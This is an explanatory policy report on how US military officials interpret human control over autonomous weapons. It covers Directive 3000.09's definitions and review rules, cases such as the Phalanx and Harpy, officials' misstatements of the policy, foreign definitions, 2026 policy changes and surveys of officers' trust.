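# How military decision-makers understand human control over autonomous weapons

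## Who decides what when an autonomous weapon is used

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has switched it on or launched it, can pick out and attack a target without anyone approving that particular attack. Militaries have had such weapons for decades. US Navy ships have carried the Phalanx, a gun that can shoot down incoming missiles on its own, since 1980, and Israel's Harpy, a drone that attacks radars, dates from the early 1990s. Newer designs use computer vision (software that recognises objects in camera images) and can keep working after jamming has cut the radio link to the operator. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, there is no public sign so far that the US military uses the large AI models behind chatbots inside autonomous weapons.

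A commander who uses an autonomous weapon often gives the order before anyone knows exactly what it will hit. The commander must therefore predict what the software will do over the next minutes or hours. Whether that prediction is right depends partly on the engineering and partly on the words used to describe the weapon, because soldiers, officials, companies and campaigners use the same terms ("autonomous", "in the loop", "control") for different arrangements.

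The United States issued the world's first policy on autonomous weapons in 2012, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025). Horowitz is a University of Pennsylvania professor whose office at the Pentagon rewrote the policy a decade later. The current version of the policy, Directive 3000.09, is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, January 2023). In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). The deadline passed in early September, but no revised text seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 definitions are still the ones to work from.

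### The American definitions

The US defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention ...". Selecting means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for attack, and engaging means using force against them. The 2012 definition, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it at the time, used the term "human operator". The 2023 version dropped "human", but this changed little because its glossary defines an operator as a person.

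The directive classes an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system as a kind of autonomous weapon, because it selects and engages targets by itself unless somebody intervenes. It is designed to let an operator end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, for instance when the weapon malfunctions. Commentators tend to present it instead as a middle level between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, as does Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

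A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may detect, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the weapon to its target, but the operator must choose which targets to engage.

That choice can cover several targets at once, as long as they form a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks or a particular flotilla. Just Security treats it as unsettled whether something as broad as "any armored vehicle" would qualify, but the Department of Defense glossary excludes both a general class of targets and a type, such as one model of tank. The glossary does not specify how long a group remains the same group once its members start to move.

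### One attack, step by step

Applied to the steps of an attack, the definitions give roughly this division of decisions:

| Step | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Autonomous, unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorise the mission | Commander | Commander | Commander |
| Choose area and time | Commander and operator | Commander and operator | Commander and operator |
| Activate | Operator | Operator | Operator |
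| Detect | Operator or software | Software | Software |
| Identify | Operator or software | Software | Software |
| Select | Operator | Software, unless the operator overrides | Software |
| Engage | Operator, or software once the operator has selected | Software, unless the operator overrides | Software |
| Stop | Operator until release, then it depends on the weapon | Operator or software | Software, at the limits people set beforehand |

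Some of these cells are less clear-cut in practice, and a hypothetical case in Just Security shows which ones. Aerial reconnaissance spots a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it.

The brigade's commander authorises the mission. A person takes this step whatever the weapon, and anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement (standing orders on when troops may use force). Software can still shape the decision. A decision-support system, which recommends targets or actions but does not release a weapon, may have put the tanks on the target list. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it mostly does not cover this earlier stage. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning,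 according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

Next, the commander and the operators decide where the swarm may attack and for how long. US policy requires testing to provide enough confidence that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If the weapon cannot do so, it must break off or get further input from the operator before continuing. Such conditions make up a delegation limit, the written terms within which software may select and engage targets and outside which it must stop or request operator input.

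An operator then launches the drones. Under the US definition, whether a weapon is autonomous depends only on what it does after activation. As the drones approach, their cameras pick up shapes and their software classifies some as tanks. This doesn't make the swarm autonomous in the US sense, because software can also detect and identify targets in a semi-autonomous weapon.

It can be unclear which targets an operator has selected. Suppose the brigade is using the drones as semi-autonomous weapons because an operator selected this one formation, but the formation scatters to find cover before the drones arrive. It is then unclear whether a single tank under some trees is one of the tanks the operator selected. According to Just Security, it is uncertain whether the swarm may go on to search for individual tanks, even inside the original area, and doing so would arguably break the link to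 the human judgment behind the launch. That worry seems right. If the software attacks any tank it finds in the area, it is working from a class of targets, and the drones are then acting as autonomous weapons under the definitions. This can happen without anyone at the brigade changing a setting, and the commander might well describe the mission afterwards as an attack on targets that people had chosen.

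Under the US definition, a weapon can be semi-autonomous even if software decides when to fire and guides it to impact, provided the operator has already picked the target. A rule that "a human pulls the trigger" would therefore be stricter than that definition.

An operator can call the drones off only if the radio link works, the design allows it, and there is enough time. Without a link, the only limits on the attack are those that people built into the software before launch.

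### Phalanx, Harpy and a homing missile

Three real types of weapon show how differently the software's part can turn out when the human part looks much the same.

The Phalanx is a Gatling gun that protects a ship against missiles, aircraft and other close threats. Navy ships have used it against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. Horowitz explains that a person normally controls the gun directly, but when more threats arrive than a person can track and engage, the operator can switch on an automatic mode in which software selects the targets and fires. Horowitz counts two human judgments, one by the commander who authorised the system to defend the ship and one by the operator who changed the mode. Neither chooses which missile the gun shoots at. The operator can intervene, but may have very little time to judge any single shot when so many threats are arriving.

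The Harpy leaves more to the software. Since the early 1990s it has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radar emitters, and Just Security calls it "arguably" an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. The "arguably" seems unnecessary if the drone is sent to find radars that nobody has individually chosen. A person decides to launch it and where to send it, but may not have known about the radar it then detects and attacks. "Enemy radars" is a class rather than a specific target group, so the provision for such groups cannot make this kind of mission semi-autonomous.

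With a lock-on-after-launch missile, the pilot fires first and the missile's seeker, the sensor in its nose, finds the target during the flight. The Department of Defense classes this as semi-autonomous only if tactics and procedures "maximize the probability" that the only targets within the seeker's reach when it switches on are ones that an operator selected. The seeker determines which object the missile hits, but the pilot has arranged the launch so that there is probably only one candidate. The classification therefore describes what is planned, and the missile may still home on another aircraft that strays into view at the wrong moment.

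Horowitz extends the example to an imagined air combat missile for use where jamming has cut communications. After launch, a computer vision algorithm searches for a target and steers the missile into it, and nobody can overrule it. He compares this with the AIM-120, a radar-guided missile already in service, and says that in both cases an accountable person authorises the use of force, and the difference is a smarter seeker. This is a fair point about accountability, but it doesn't address who selects the target, which is central to the definitions. A pilot who fires at a particular bomber has selected a target, while one who fires towards an area where enemy bombers are likely to be has left the selection to the algorithm, even if the two missiles are identical.

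A person authorised force in every one of these cases, but the cases differ in what that person knew about the target at the last point where a human decision could still change the outcome. The pilot targeting a bomber knew which aircraft the missile was meant to hit. The Phalanx operator knew that the ship was under attack and roughly what was attacking it. Whoever launched the Harpy knew only what kind of target it was meant to attack and where.

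### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the public debate uses different terms. A human *in* the loop must approve each attack. A human *on* the loop can watch the weapon and stop an attack. Humans *out of* the loop can do neither once the weapon is active. Just Security matches "in the loop" roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised one.

The loop labels fit these weapons only roughly. The homing missile is semi-autonomous, but a human gives approval before launch, and afterward there may be no loop for anyone to be in. With the Phalanx, an operator goes from "in the loop" to "on the loop" by changing the gun's mode, so the labels fit operating modes (settings that fix which decisions the system makes itself) better than they fit the gun.

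People can also mean different things by "the loop". Horowitz separates the tactical level, where somebody fires at something, from the operational level, where somebody approves a mission and sends forces out. A commander who approved the mission is in the operational loop even if nobody approves individual shots. Two officers can therefore agree that a human must always be in the loop while one means approving the mission and the other means firing the weapon. Horowitz would retire the phrase for this reason. It does not appear in Directive 3000.09, although officials sometimes cite it as a requirement. It does appear in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which commits the US to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

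### Human judgment and human control

The directive instead requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Horowitz takes this to mean that a person makes an informed decision before force is used, so that someone is accountable and the attack is lawful. "Appropriate" has no formal definition. According to Just Security, the US Mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which the weapon operates. It also depends on the weapon's function, the time available and the ways the weapon might fail.

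One of Horowitz's hypothetical cases shows how broadly the standard can be interpreted. The US Air Force is developing collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside piloted ones, with a pilot overseeing any use of force. Horowitz imagines a second generation that commanders could authorise to attack enemy bombers in an active war zone, firing missiles once the aircraft's software had identified the bombers. In his view, the commander who authorises the mission supplies the human judgment and is responsible for the result, even though no one approves an attack on any particular bomber. He is more cautious about an autonomous tank, which would encounter a much wider variety of targets and circumstances and would probably need close oversight and a narrower mission.

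The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and many states favour a rival standard, "meaningful human control", under which people must keep substantive control over target selection and attack. The phrase is about as vague as the American one, and its supporters may draw the line in different places. The difference in emphasis still matters for the uncrewed jets, because people can finish exercising judgment before the weapon is activated, but control over target selection must cover the selection itself, whenever in the attack it happens. A general permission to attack bombers may well not meet this standard.

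The US government has consistently opposed the phrase because, according to Horowitz, it implies a level of supervision that many existing precision-guided weapons do not meet, let alone unguided ones such as artillery shells, which nobody supervises in flight. This objection is strong if "control" means watching the weapon and being able to intervene until impact. It is weaker if "control" means that a person decides what the weapon will attack, because the gunner who aims a shell makes that decision, and the shell cannot choose another target. Much of the disagreement is about which meaning a treaty would adopt, but a treaty is not close. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that the two countries looked set in November 2026 to oppose even opening negotiations on legally binding rules.

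The American standard depends heavily on what people understand beforehand. If the decisive human judgment comes before launch, it can only be as good as the commander's understanding of what will follow. The Department of Defense acknowledges this in its directive, which calls for interfaces that clearly show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will, and for training that teaches both commanders and operators how a weapon's autonomy works and where it fails.

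### What a commander can be wrong about

A commander's understanding of an autonomous weapon has at least three parts: what the weapon can do, what it is set to do now, and what the rules permit. The commander can be right about one part and wrong about another.

The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril show that what a weapon can do by itself may differ from what it is allowed to do in use. According to Just Security, an Altius can carry out an entire mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an "operator on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. In a 2023 interview, however, the company's chief executive said that once the drone has identified a potential target, the operator must make the final decision on whether to engage, which puts a human in the loop. Someone who knows the drone's abilities and someone who has only seen it in use could therefore disagree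 about whether it is an autonomous weapon, and both would have evidence.

Beliefs about what a weapon can do include beliefs about how well it performs. Researchers use the term automation bias when people rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion when people reject output that is accurate enough to rely on. Calibrated trust is reliance that rises and falls with how well the system performs. Performance varies with the setting, so no fixed amount of trust will be right everywhere. A commander who has watched software pick out warships at sea has learned rather little about how well it would work in a town. Horowitz's rule of thumb is that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to imagine autonomous weapons working well.

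A weapon's operating mode determines what it is set to do at a given moment. A crew can know the Phalanx thoroughly and still be mistaken about whether it is in automatic mode, an error that specialists call mode confusion. Outsiders have even more difficulty telling which mode a weapon is in. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya's civil war, among them the Kargu-2, a Turkish strike drone. Its manufacturer, STM, states that a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes in full. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous in Libya, based on accounts of it attacking convoys and retreating fighters without a data link. Just Security notes that STM disputes this. Evidence that the drone was able to attack without an operator would not settle the dispute, which is partly about how someone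 had set it up for those attacks.

Whether a weapon has permission to act by itself is a separate question, and the US definitions make it needlessly hard to answer. They define an autonomous weapon as one that *can* select and engage targets by itself, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one *intended* to engage only targets an operator has selected. A drone that can choose targets, but that its users always set to ask first, seems to meet both definitions. Just Security resolves this by reading "autonomous" as both able and authorised to act by itself. The directive's approval rules support this reading. Many autonomous weapons need senior review, an extra approval by top defence officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review only if they have no mode in which they are "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system".

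A commander might have a drone with a working autonomous mode and an operator who could switch it on, but still lack permission to use that mode because the Pentagon has approved the drone only for semi-autonomous use. The directive makes the heads of the US combatant commands, the officers who run American operations in each region, responsible for preventing such use without specific approval. A commander may also leave an approved mode switched off in the mistaken belief that policy forbids it. A software update can change what the weapon is able to do, and if the new algorithms differ substantially from the approved ones, the weapon needs another senior review. The White House memorandum also orders a review of the directive every year, so the permitted uses of an unchanged weapon may change too.

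## What officials say the rules require, compared with the rules

Outsiders can check a commander's beliefs about the rules more easily than beliefs about the software, because the main American rule, Directive 3000.09, is a public document of about two dozen pages. Several senior officials have said that it requires a human to approve attacks. It does not, though some of the officials accused of misreading it have a better defence than their critics allow.

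### What the directive requires

Most of the directive covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, a requirement since 2012. The weapons must pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures, lawyers must review them, and the armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise that judgment.

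Under the Department of Defense's 2023 directive, some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, the stage that follows early research and design. The officials are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. These weapons need a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

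Officials must verify seven points before development and seven before fielding. The points checked before development mostly concern design and plans, such as whether the weapon's targeting logic accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, officials need a demonstration that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgment with the interface and training provided, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

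An autonomous weapon that is supervised by an operator and fires at objects rather than people does not need senior review if it defends a staffed base or a crewed ship or vehicle against attacks that leave little time to respond or arrive in overwhelming numbers, or if it protects uncrewed vehicles or vessels. Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects are also exempt. The directive does not ban any other autonomous weapons, including those that would select people as targets, but it requires both senior approvals for them.

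In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review at the request of any official who would normally conduct it. The waiver covers only the review and its checks, so the judgment standard, the testing rules and the law of war still apply.

The earlier version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), was still in force in 2021, when two Army officers made the best-known statements about what it required. Human Rights Watch compared the two versions in 2023 and found that the newer version kept the older one's basic structure and substance, including the judgment standard and the waiver.

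### A colonel, a general and a press statement

In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who was in charge of capabilities and requirements at the Pentagon's joint office for defence against small drones, said, "We don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop." He said existing policy required a human "within the decision cycle at some point to authorize the engagement".

Two months later General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, which plans the Army's modernisation, said that in his view, if a weapon was going to kill someone, "you have to have a human in that decision-making process". He thought this was "well within our current policies". In its report on his remarks, the news site Breaking Defense described such a requirement as official policy.

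Gregory Allen, a policy analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, discussed both remarks in the center's 2022 paper *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. He called Pelini "simply wrong" and cited Murray's remark as evidence that the misconception reached the highest ranks. The policy expressly exempted supervised weapons that shoot down drones attacking a base from senior review. Allen found it remarkable that Pelini, who was responsible for counter-drone requirements, apparently believed the policy forbade them.

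If "out of the loop" meant unsupervised, Pelini was right that nobody had the authority "right now". The exemption for defensive weapons covers only those that an operator supervises, so a counter-drone gun with nobody watching it would have needed senior approval. In FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*, Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, confirmed that no part of the department had triggered the full review.

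His explanation is harder to defend, and whether it is right depends on what he meant by authorising "the engagement". If he meant that a person must approve each shot, he was wrong. If he meant that an operator must switch the system on when an attack begins, as a Phalanx operator does, then "at some point" describes that arrangement quite well. The quotation alone doesn't show which he meant. The difference matters a lot in his job because it determines whether he would ask manufacturers for an automatic mode at all.

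The evidence that Murray got the rules wrong is weaker. He described a personal limit and said that policy accommodated it, which would be true even if policy allowed much more. The claim that policy *required* a human in the decision came from the news site. But a general who decides what the Army should develop can rule out a weapon through personal preference as effectively as by misreading a directive, and a study of errors about the rules would not include such cases.

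An unnamed Defense Department official made a clearer mistake in June 2026, in a statement for NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The official first promised that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", which could refer to a commander approving a mission. But the official then cited Directive 3000.09 to claim that "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by its ability to act without further intervention by an operator. The statement could be true if the operator who switches the weapon on counts as being in the loop, but then the phrase would apply to any weapon that a person activates, and the public would learn nothing from it about who picks the targets.

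### Horowitz's three myths

In May 2025, after leaving the Pentagon, Horowitz listed three persistent myths about the policy his office had rewritten: that it prohibits some or all autonomous weapons, that it requires a human in the tactical loop, and that it restricts research, prototyping and experiments. He recalled that before the rewrite, many people inside the department believed autonomous weapons were prohibited, while advocacy groups outside seemed to think the department was secretly stockpiling them. A Lawfare article also said that many people inside and outside the department wrongly believe the directive bans certain kinds of weapons.

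Horowitz reads the directive's text on prohibition correctly. A weapon that needs senior review and has not had it is still off limits for now, so an officer who tells a subordinate "we can't field that" may be describing current permissions accurately. The mistake is to think that nobody could grant permission. Just Security says a natural reading of the directive is that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapons. This also goes beyond the text, which sets out how such a weapon would get approval but does not show whether any has been approved.

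Horowitz considers the human-in-the-loop myth the most pernicious, but his own argument excuses officials more on this myth than on any other. He writes that, in the operational sense of "human in the loop", a human is always responsible for the use of force. An official who says "a human is always in the loop" and means the commander who authorised the mission therefore agrees with Horowitz on the substance. An interviewer would have to ask a follow-up question to find out whether that official has misunderstood the policy, such as whether a person must approve each target before the weapon fires. None of the published quotations includes an answer to such a question.

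Officials also borrow terms from campaigners on the other side of the debate, such as "meaningful human control". Horowitz mentions a senior Air Force official who spoke of the service's commitment to it, but adds that the official meant control over the use of force rather than over an individual weapon.

Horowitz overstates his case when he writes that nothing in the directive regulates experimentation and prototyping. No senior approval is necessary until formal development, but the directive's opening paragraphs apply it to the "design, development, acquisition, testing, fielding, and employment" of these weapons, and an officer who read that list could reasonably conclude that it covered early work. The approval rules can also apply to prototypes, because the directive's definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments but includes placing a prototype into operational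 use. A unit can therefore take an experimental autonomous drone to a test range without senior approval, but may well need approval to take the same drone to war.

The department had already rewritten the text to try to clear up the confusion. In January 2023, Horowitz told reporters that the new version was not a major change of policy and that one of its aims was "a common understanding both inside and outside the Pentagon", according to Breaking Defense. He was still correcting the same misunderstandings more than two years later, and the statement to NOTUS came a year after that.

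Some officials describe the policy accurately. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary who signed the 2023 directive, launched a programme called Replicator the same year to field thousands of cheap drones. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports her saying that Replicator's drones were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons, and that the department had worked with autonomous weapons for decades, including Aegis destroyers and the Phalanx.

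Allen and Horowitz both wanted the Pentagon to explain its policy better, and they chose their examples to illustrate a problem. Their quotations show that senior people have described the rules wrongly, or at least confusingly, but not how common this is. Nobody has counted the officials who described the rules correctly, and Horowitz based his "many" on his experience at the Pentagon.

### Holding back from weapons the policy allows

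Allen and Horowitz both fear that misunderstandings of the rules will stop the military from building useful weapons. Horowitz says imaginary barriers become real ones. A programme manager who thinks the rules forbid an automatic mode leaves it out of the specification, so no contractor builds it, even though no senior official has rejected it. Horowitz worries particularly about a war in the Pacific, where jamming could cut the links that remotely operated weapons depend on.

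This is plausible, but neither author names a weapon that somebody cancelled or failed to propose because they misread the rules. The best circumstantial evidence is that for years nobody used the review. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed to go through it, and Allen wrote in 2022 that no organisation in the department had even tried. A mistaken belief among officers that autonomous weapons were illegal would explain this, but so would several other things. Allen took the lack of attempts as perhaps the strongest proof of how demanding the review was. The Congressional Research Service gave a simpler explanation in 2019, that the United States was not known to be developing weapons that would need it.

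Allen and Horowitz also disagree about how hard the review is. Allen calls it "incredibly rigorous" and says the 2012 version had eleven extra requirements, each needing considerable evidence. Horowitz describes it as a simple checklist of things that any weapon should satisfy anyway. They were writing about different versions, but Horowitz thinks the newer one mostly restates existing obligations. If Allen's description is closer to the truth, an officer who avoids autonomous modes may understand the policy and have decided that the paperwork isn't worth the effort. That officer would need a shorter process or a stronger reason to go through it, because a better explanation of the rules wouldn't help.

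Nobody outside the department can now tell whether the record has changed. At a briefing for campaigners in January 2023, an official declined to say whether any weapon had gone through the process, saying he could not comment on individual systems. Breaking Defense called this a stark contrast with the clear answer given in 2019. DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon again that October, and in June 2026 it still described the department as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the directive.

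### The opposite worry

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic analyzed the 2023 directive and worried that it permits too much. The directive does not prohibit any autonomous weapons, even those that target people. It does not define an "appropriate" level of human judgment or make clear who decides what is appropriate. It binds only the Department of Defense, so it does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones. The department can also waive the directive's review in an emergency.

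The point about waivers is sound but needs qualifying. A waived weapon must still allow appropriate human judgment and undergo testing. The waiver removes the requirement that three senior officials review the evidence and confirm that the weapon meets these requirements. Because the standard for human judgment is so loosely worded, much of its force comes from that confirmation. Lawmakers have drafted a partial remedy. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation, reproduces a provision that would add a duty to give notice of such waivers to the US Code.

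Human Rights Watch also objects that the 2023 version dropped several references to "control". The 2012 text mentioned failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", a phrase the new version omits. A Pentagon official told campaigners that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment. Human Rights Watch sees that difference as a reason to keep the word, because control covers the physical act of stopping a weapon as well as the mental act of deciding. The group also objects that testing must now give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon is robust, where the 2012 text said "ensure". No test programme can ensure that software will never fail, so the new wording is arguably more accurate, but it leaves officials to decide how much confidence is enough.

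Even this careful critique mistakenly says that the exemption for local defence applies to "semi-autonomous systems", when it applies to operator-supervised *autonomous* ones. The error hides the directive's main concession, which allows some weapons that choose their own targets to go into service without senior review.

Human Rights Watch and Horowitz can both be right. Lower-ranking officers may think the rules are stricter than they are, while senior officials keep wide discretion over approvals and waivers. The inaccurate claim that "a human is always in the loop" may then lead a programme manager to think an automatic mode is forbidden, and a voter to think the government has promised a safeguard that it has not.

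### The same word in other countries

Governments have argued about autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade without agreeing on a definition. Officials from two countries can therefore disagree about whether a weapon is autonomous even when they agree on everything it does.

China defines lethal autonomous weapons very narrowly. Its 2018 position paper for the UN talks listed five characteristics: they are lethal, no human intervenes at any stage of the task, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill regardless of conditions and targets, and they can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. In a 2022 paper, China divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones and defined the unacceptable ones by much the same list.

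Britain's Ministry of Defence used a different but also demanding definition of autonomy in its 2017 doctrine on uncrewed aircraft. An autonomous system had to understand higher-level intent and work out for itself how to achieve it, while a machine that followed pre-set rules was only automated. The ministry's 2022 policy on military AI avoided the problem of definition by opposing weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". In 2023, a House of Lords committee was surprised to find that the government had no working definition of an autonomous weapon.

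In 2021, France's defence ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons, meaning ones that could change their own operating rules and act without any assessment by commanders. It was willing to accept, under conditions, lethal weapons that make some decisions within limits set by commanders.

The Harpy drone shows how much these definitions differ. According to CSIS, it can circle over an area for up to nine hours, compare the signals it detects with a stored library of enemy radars, and attack a match with no human in the loop. Its manufacturer calls it autonomous, and it fits the US definition. It doesn't seem to meet China's 2018 criteria, because it attacks only radars and does not learn. Under the 2017 British doctrine, it would probably have counted as automated, and the French committee would presumably have classed it as a weapon with limited autonomy. An official from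 China, Britain or France could therefore have sincerely said that their country had no autonomous weapons, even if it had bought a drone like the Harpy.

The word "autonomy" also causes problems inside the Pentagon. Allen cites an official in its hypersonic weapons office who said in 2020 that he wanted future missiles to use autonomy to "optimize flight characteristics". Autonomy in steering does not affect who selects the target or whether the directive requires a review. But a foreign government could easily misunderstand the word when it is used about a missile that might carry a nuclear warhead.

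### US policy in December 2026

No updated directive appears to be public three months after the deadline in President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to what the department requires. The department may have finished a new version without publishing it, although it cleared the 2023 one for public release. Some of the new policy could also be in the classified annex on "sensitive national security issues" that the memorandum called for.

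The memorandum gives few instructions for the update. The update should account for the fast-changing abilities of AI, ensure the "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command, and fit a general policy of faster adoption with reliable technology and accountable commanders. The memorandum doesn't mention a human in the loop, and neither keeps nor drops the standard of appropriate human judgment. It does require all military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Whoever drafts the update will have to choose how strictly to read this definition. A strict reading would make it a tougher rule than the 2023 directive, because nobody can monitor or correct a weapon that has lost its radio link. A looser reading, on which engineers can correct the software after the mission,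 would change little.

Some lawmakers expect the update to weaken the rules. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter how the department would reduce the risks of any revision that shortens testing or limits commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he warned the US could lose access to foreign bases and airspace because of accidents, and that adversaries might therefore cause such accidents deliberately by manipulating hastily fielded weapons.

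Gallego slightly overstates the existing rules when he says the directive ensures that weapons "allow for termination". The directive has a rule on breaking off an engagement or seeking further input, and it requires clear procedures for switching functions off. But only operator-supervised weapons have to let a person stop an engagement under way.

Congress may write part of the policy into law. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", and would make law some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons, NOTUS reported in June. The bill does not specify what that judgment involves. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to ensure that humans keep authority over the lethal use of force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill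 would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. A Senate committee had approved its package by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If these provisions pass as described, officials will be able to say truthfully that the law requires human judgment or human authority. But a commander who approves a mission arguably exercises both, so the law would still leave unclear what it means for a human to be in the loop.

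The Pentagon is reorganising the people who buy and use these weapons. In July Hegseth created a single manager for uncrewed systems who reports directly to the top of the department (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers to buy equipment and prepare forces that the Army, Navy and other services normally hold. He wants it to "fuse procurement with operations at scale", so that troops, engineers and entrepreneurs can adapt weapons together quickly and repeatedly (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

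The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. A planning team called Project Agincourt has until 1 October 2027 to bring it to initial capability. Vincent (2026) obtained an internal memo of 30 November, reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The memo calls for talks with Congress about the command's powers by the end of December and the nomination of a four-star commander by 7 January. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, Hegseth is expected to delegate powers he already has, according to the memo.

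None of this changes who must approve an autonomous weapon. The directive covers every organisation in the department, so it would bind the new command from its first day, and the command's head is not among the officials who conduct senior reviews. The number of reviews is more likely to change. In 2022 Allen asked whether a weapon would need another senior review every time its machine-learning software was retrained. Under the 2023 text, it needs one only if the changes are substantial enough to fall outside the earlier approval. The new command would be built to revise its drones every few weeks, and somebody would have to judge each time whether the earlier approval still covered them.

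## Surveys of officers, cadets and soldiers

Surveys can measure how common a belief is, unlike a few quotations from officials. Researchers have questioned more than 1,500 officers, cadets and soldiers, most of them in the United States and Australia, about autonomous weapons and military AI. Respondents tend to be more comfortable with a weapon when a person keeps some control over it. None of the researchers asked them to predict when a particular weapon would act by itself.

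### Senior American officers

Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, published the most detailed of these studies in *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026). In October 2023 he surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, where the US military's future generals and admirals study. Nearly a hundred gave usable answers, according to his account for West Point's Modern War Institute. He asked them to imagine a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology against an equally strong enemy.

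Lushenko used a conjoint survey, in which respondents rate imaginary products with randomly chosen features. Each officer rated nine versions of the technology, each with a randomly chosen level for nine features: where the technology operates, its purpose, its precision, how much humans control it, how many civilians it harms, how many US soldiers it saves, how much it helps the mission, who regulates it and which other country has it. Officers rated their trust from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

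Because the computer picked each feature independently, the fully autonomous versions were on average no more precise or deadly than the others. Lushenko could therefore compare average trust in the two sets of versions and attribute the difference to autonomy. Changing so many features at once also makes it harder for officers to give the answer they think a superior would like.

| Feature | Change | Effect on trust (0 to 1) |
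|---|---|---|
| Human control | From partial human control to full autonomy | −0.09 |
| Purpose | From strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 |
| Purpose | From strikes to protection | +0.05 (weaker evidence) |
| Precision | From moderate to maximum | +0.11 |
| Regulation | From none to international | +0.09 |
| Civilian casualties | From 0–2 to the highest level | −0.31 |
| Help to the mission | From medium to high | +0.05 |

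Average trust was 0.68 for versions with partial human control and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones, a difference of about a third of a point on the original five-point scale. Both averages are above the midpoint, so on average the officers leaned slightly towards trusting even the fully autonomous versions. Lushenko (2024) wrote in *Trust but verify* that service members "question the merits of human-machine teaming", which seems a little strong for these numbers. The highest level of civilian casualties did lower average trust to 0.47, below the midpoint.

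The officers trusted manually operated versions less than those that shared control between person and machine, so they did not simply want as much human control as possible. They were most wary of fully autonomous systems with a lethal purpose, and Lushenko estimates the effect of combining autonomy with strikes at −0.12. One officer wanted accuracy above 95 percent for strike systems "without a human to hold accountable", which better software could provide. Another raised an objection that better software could not resolve, writing that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision".

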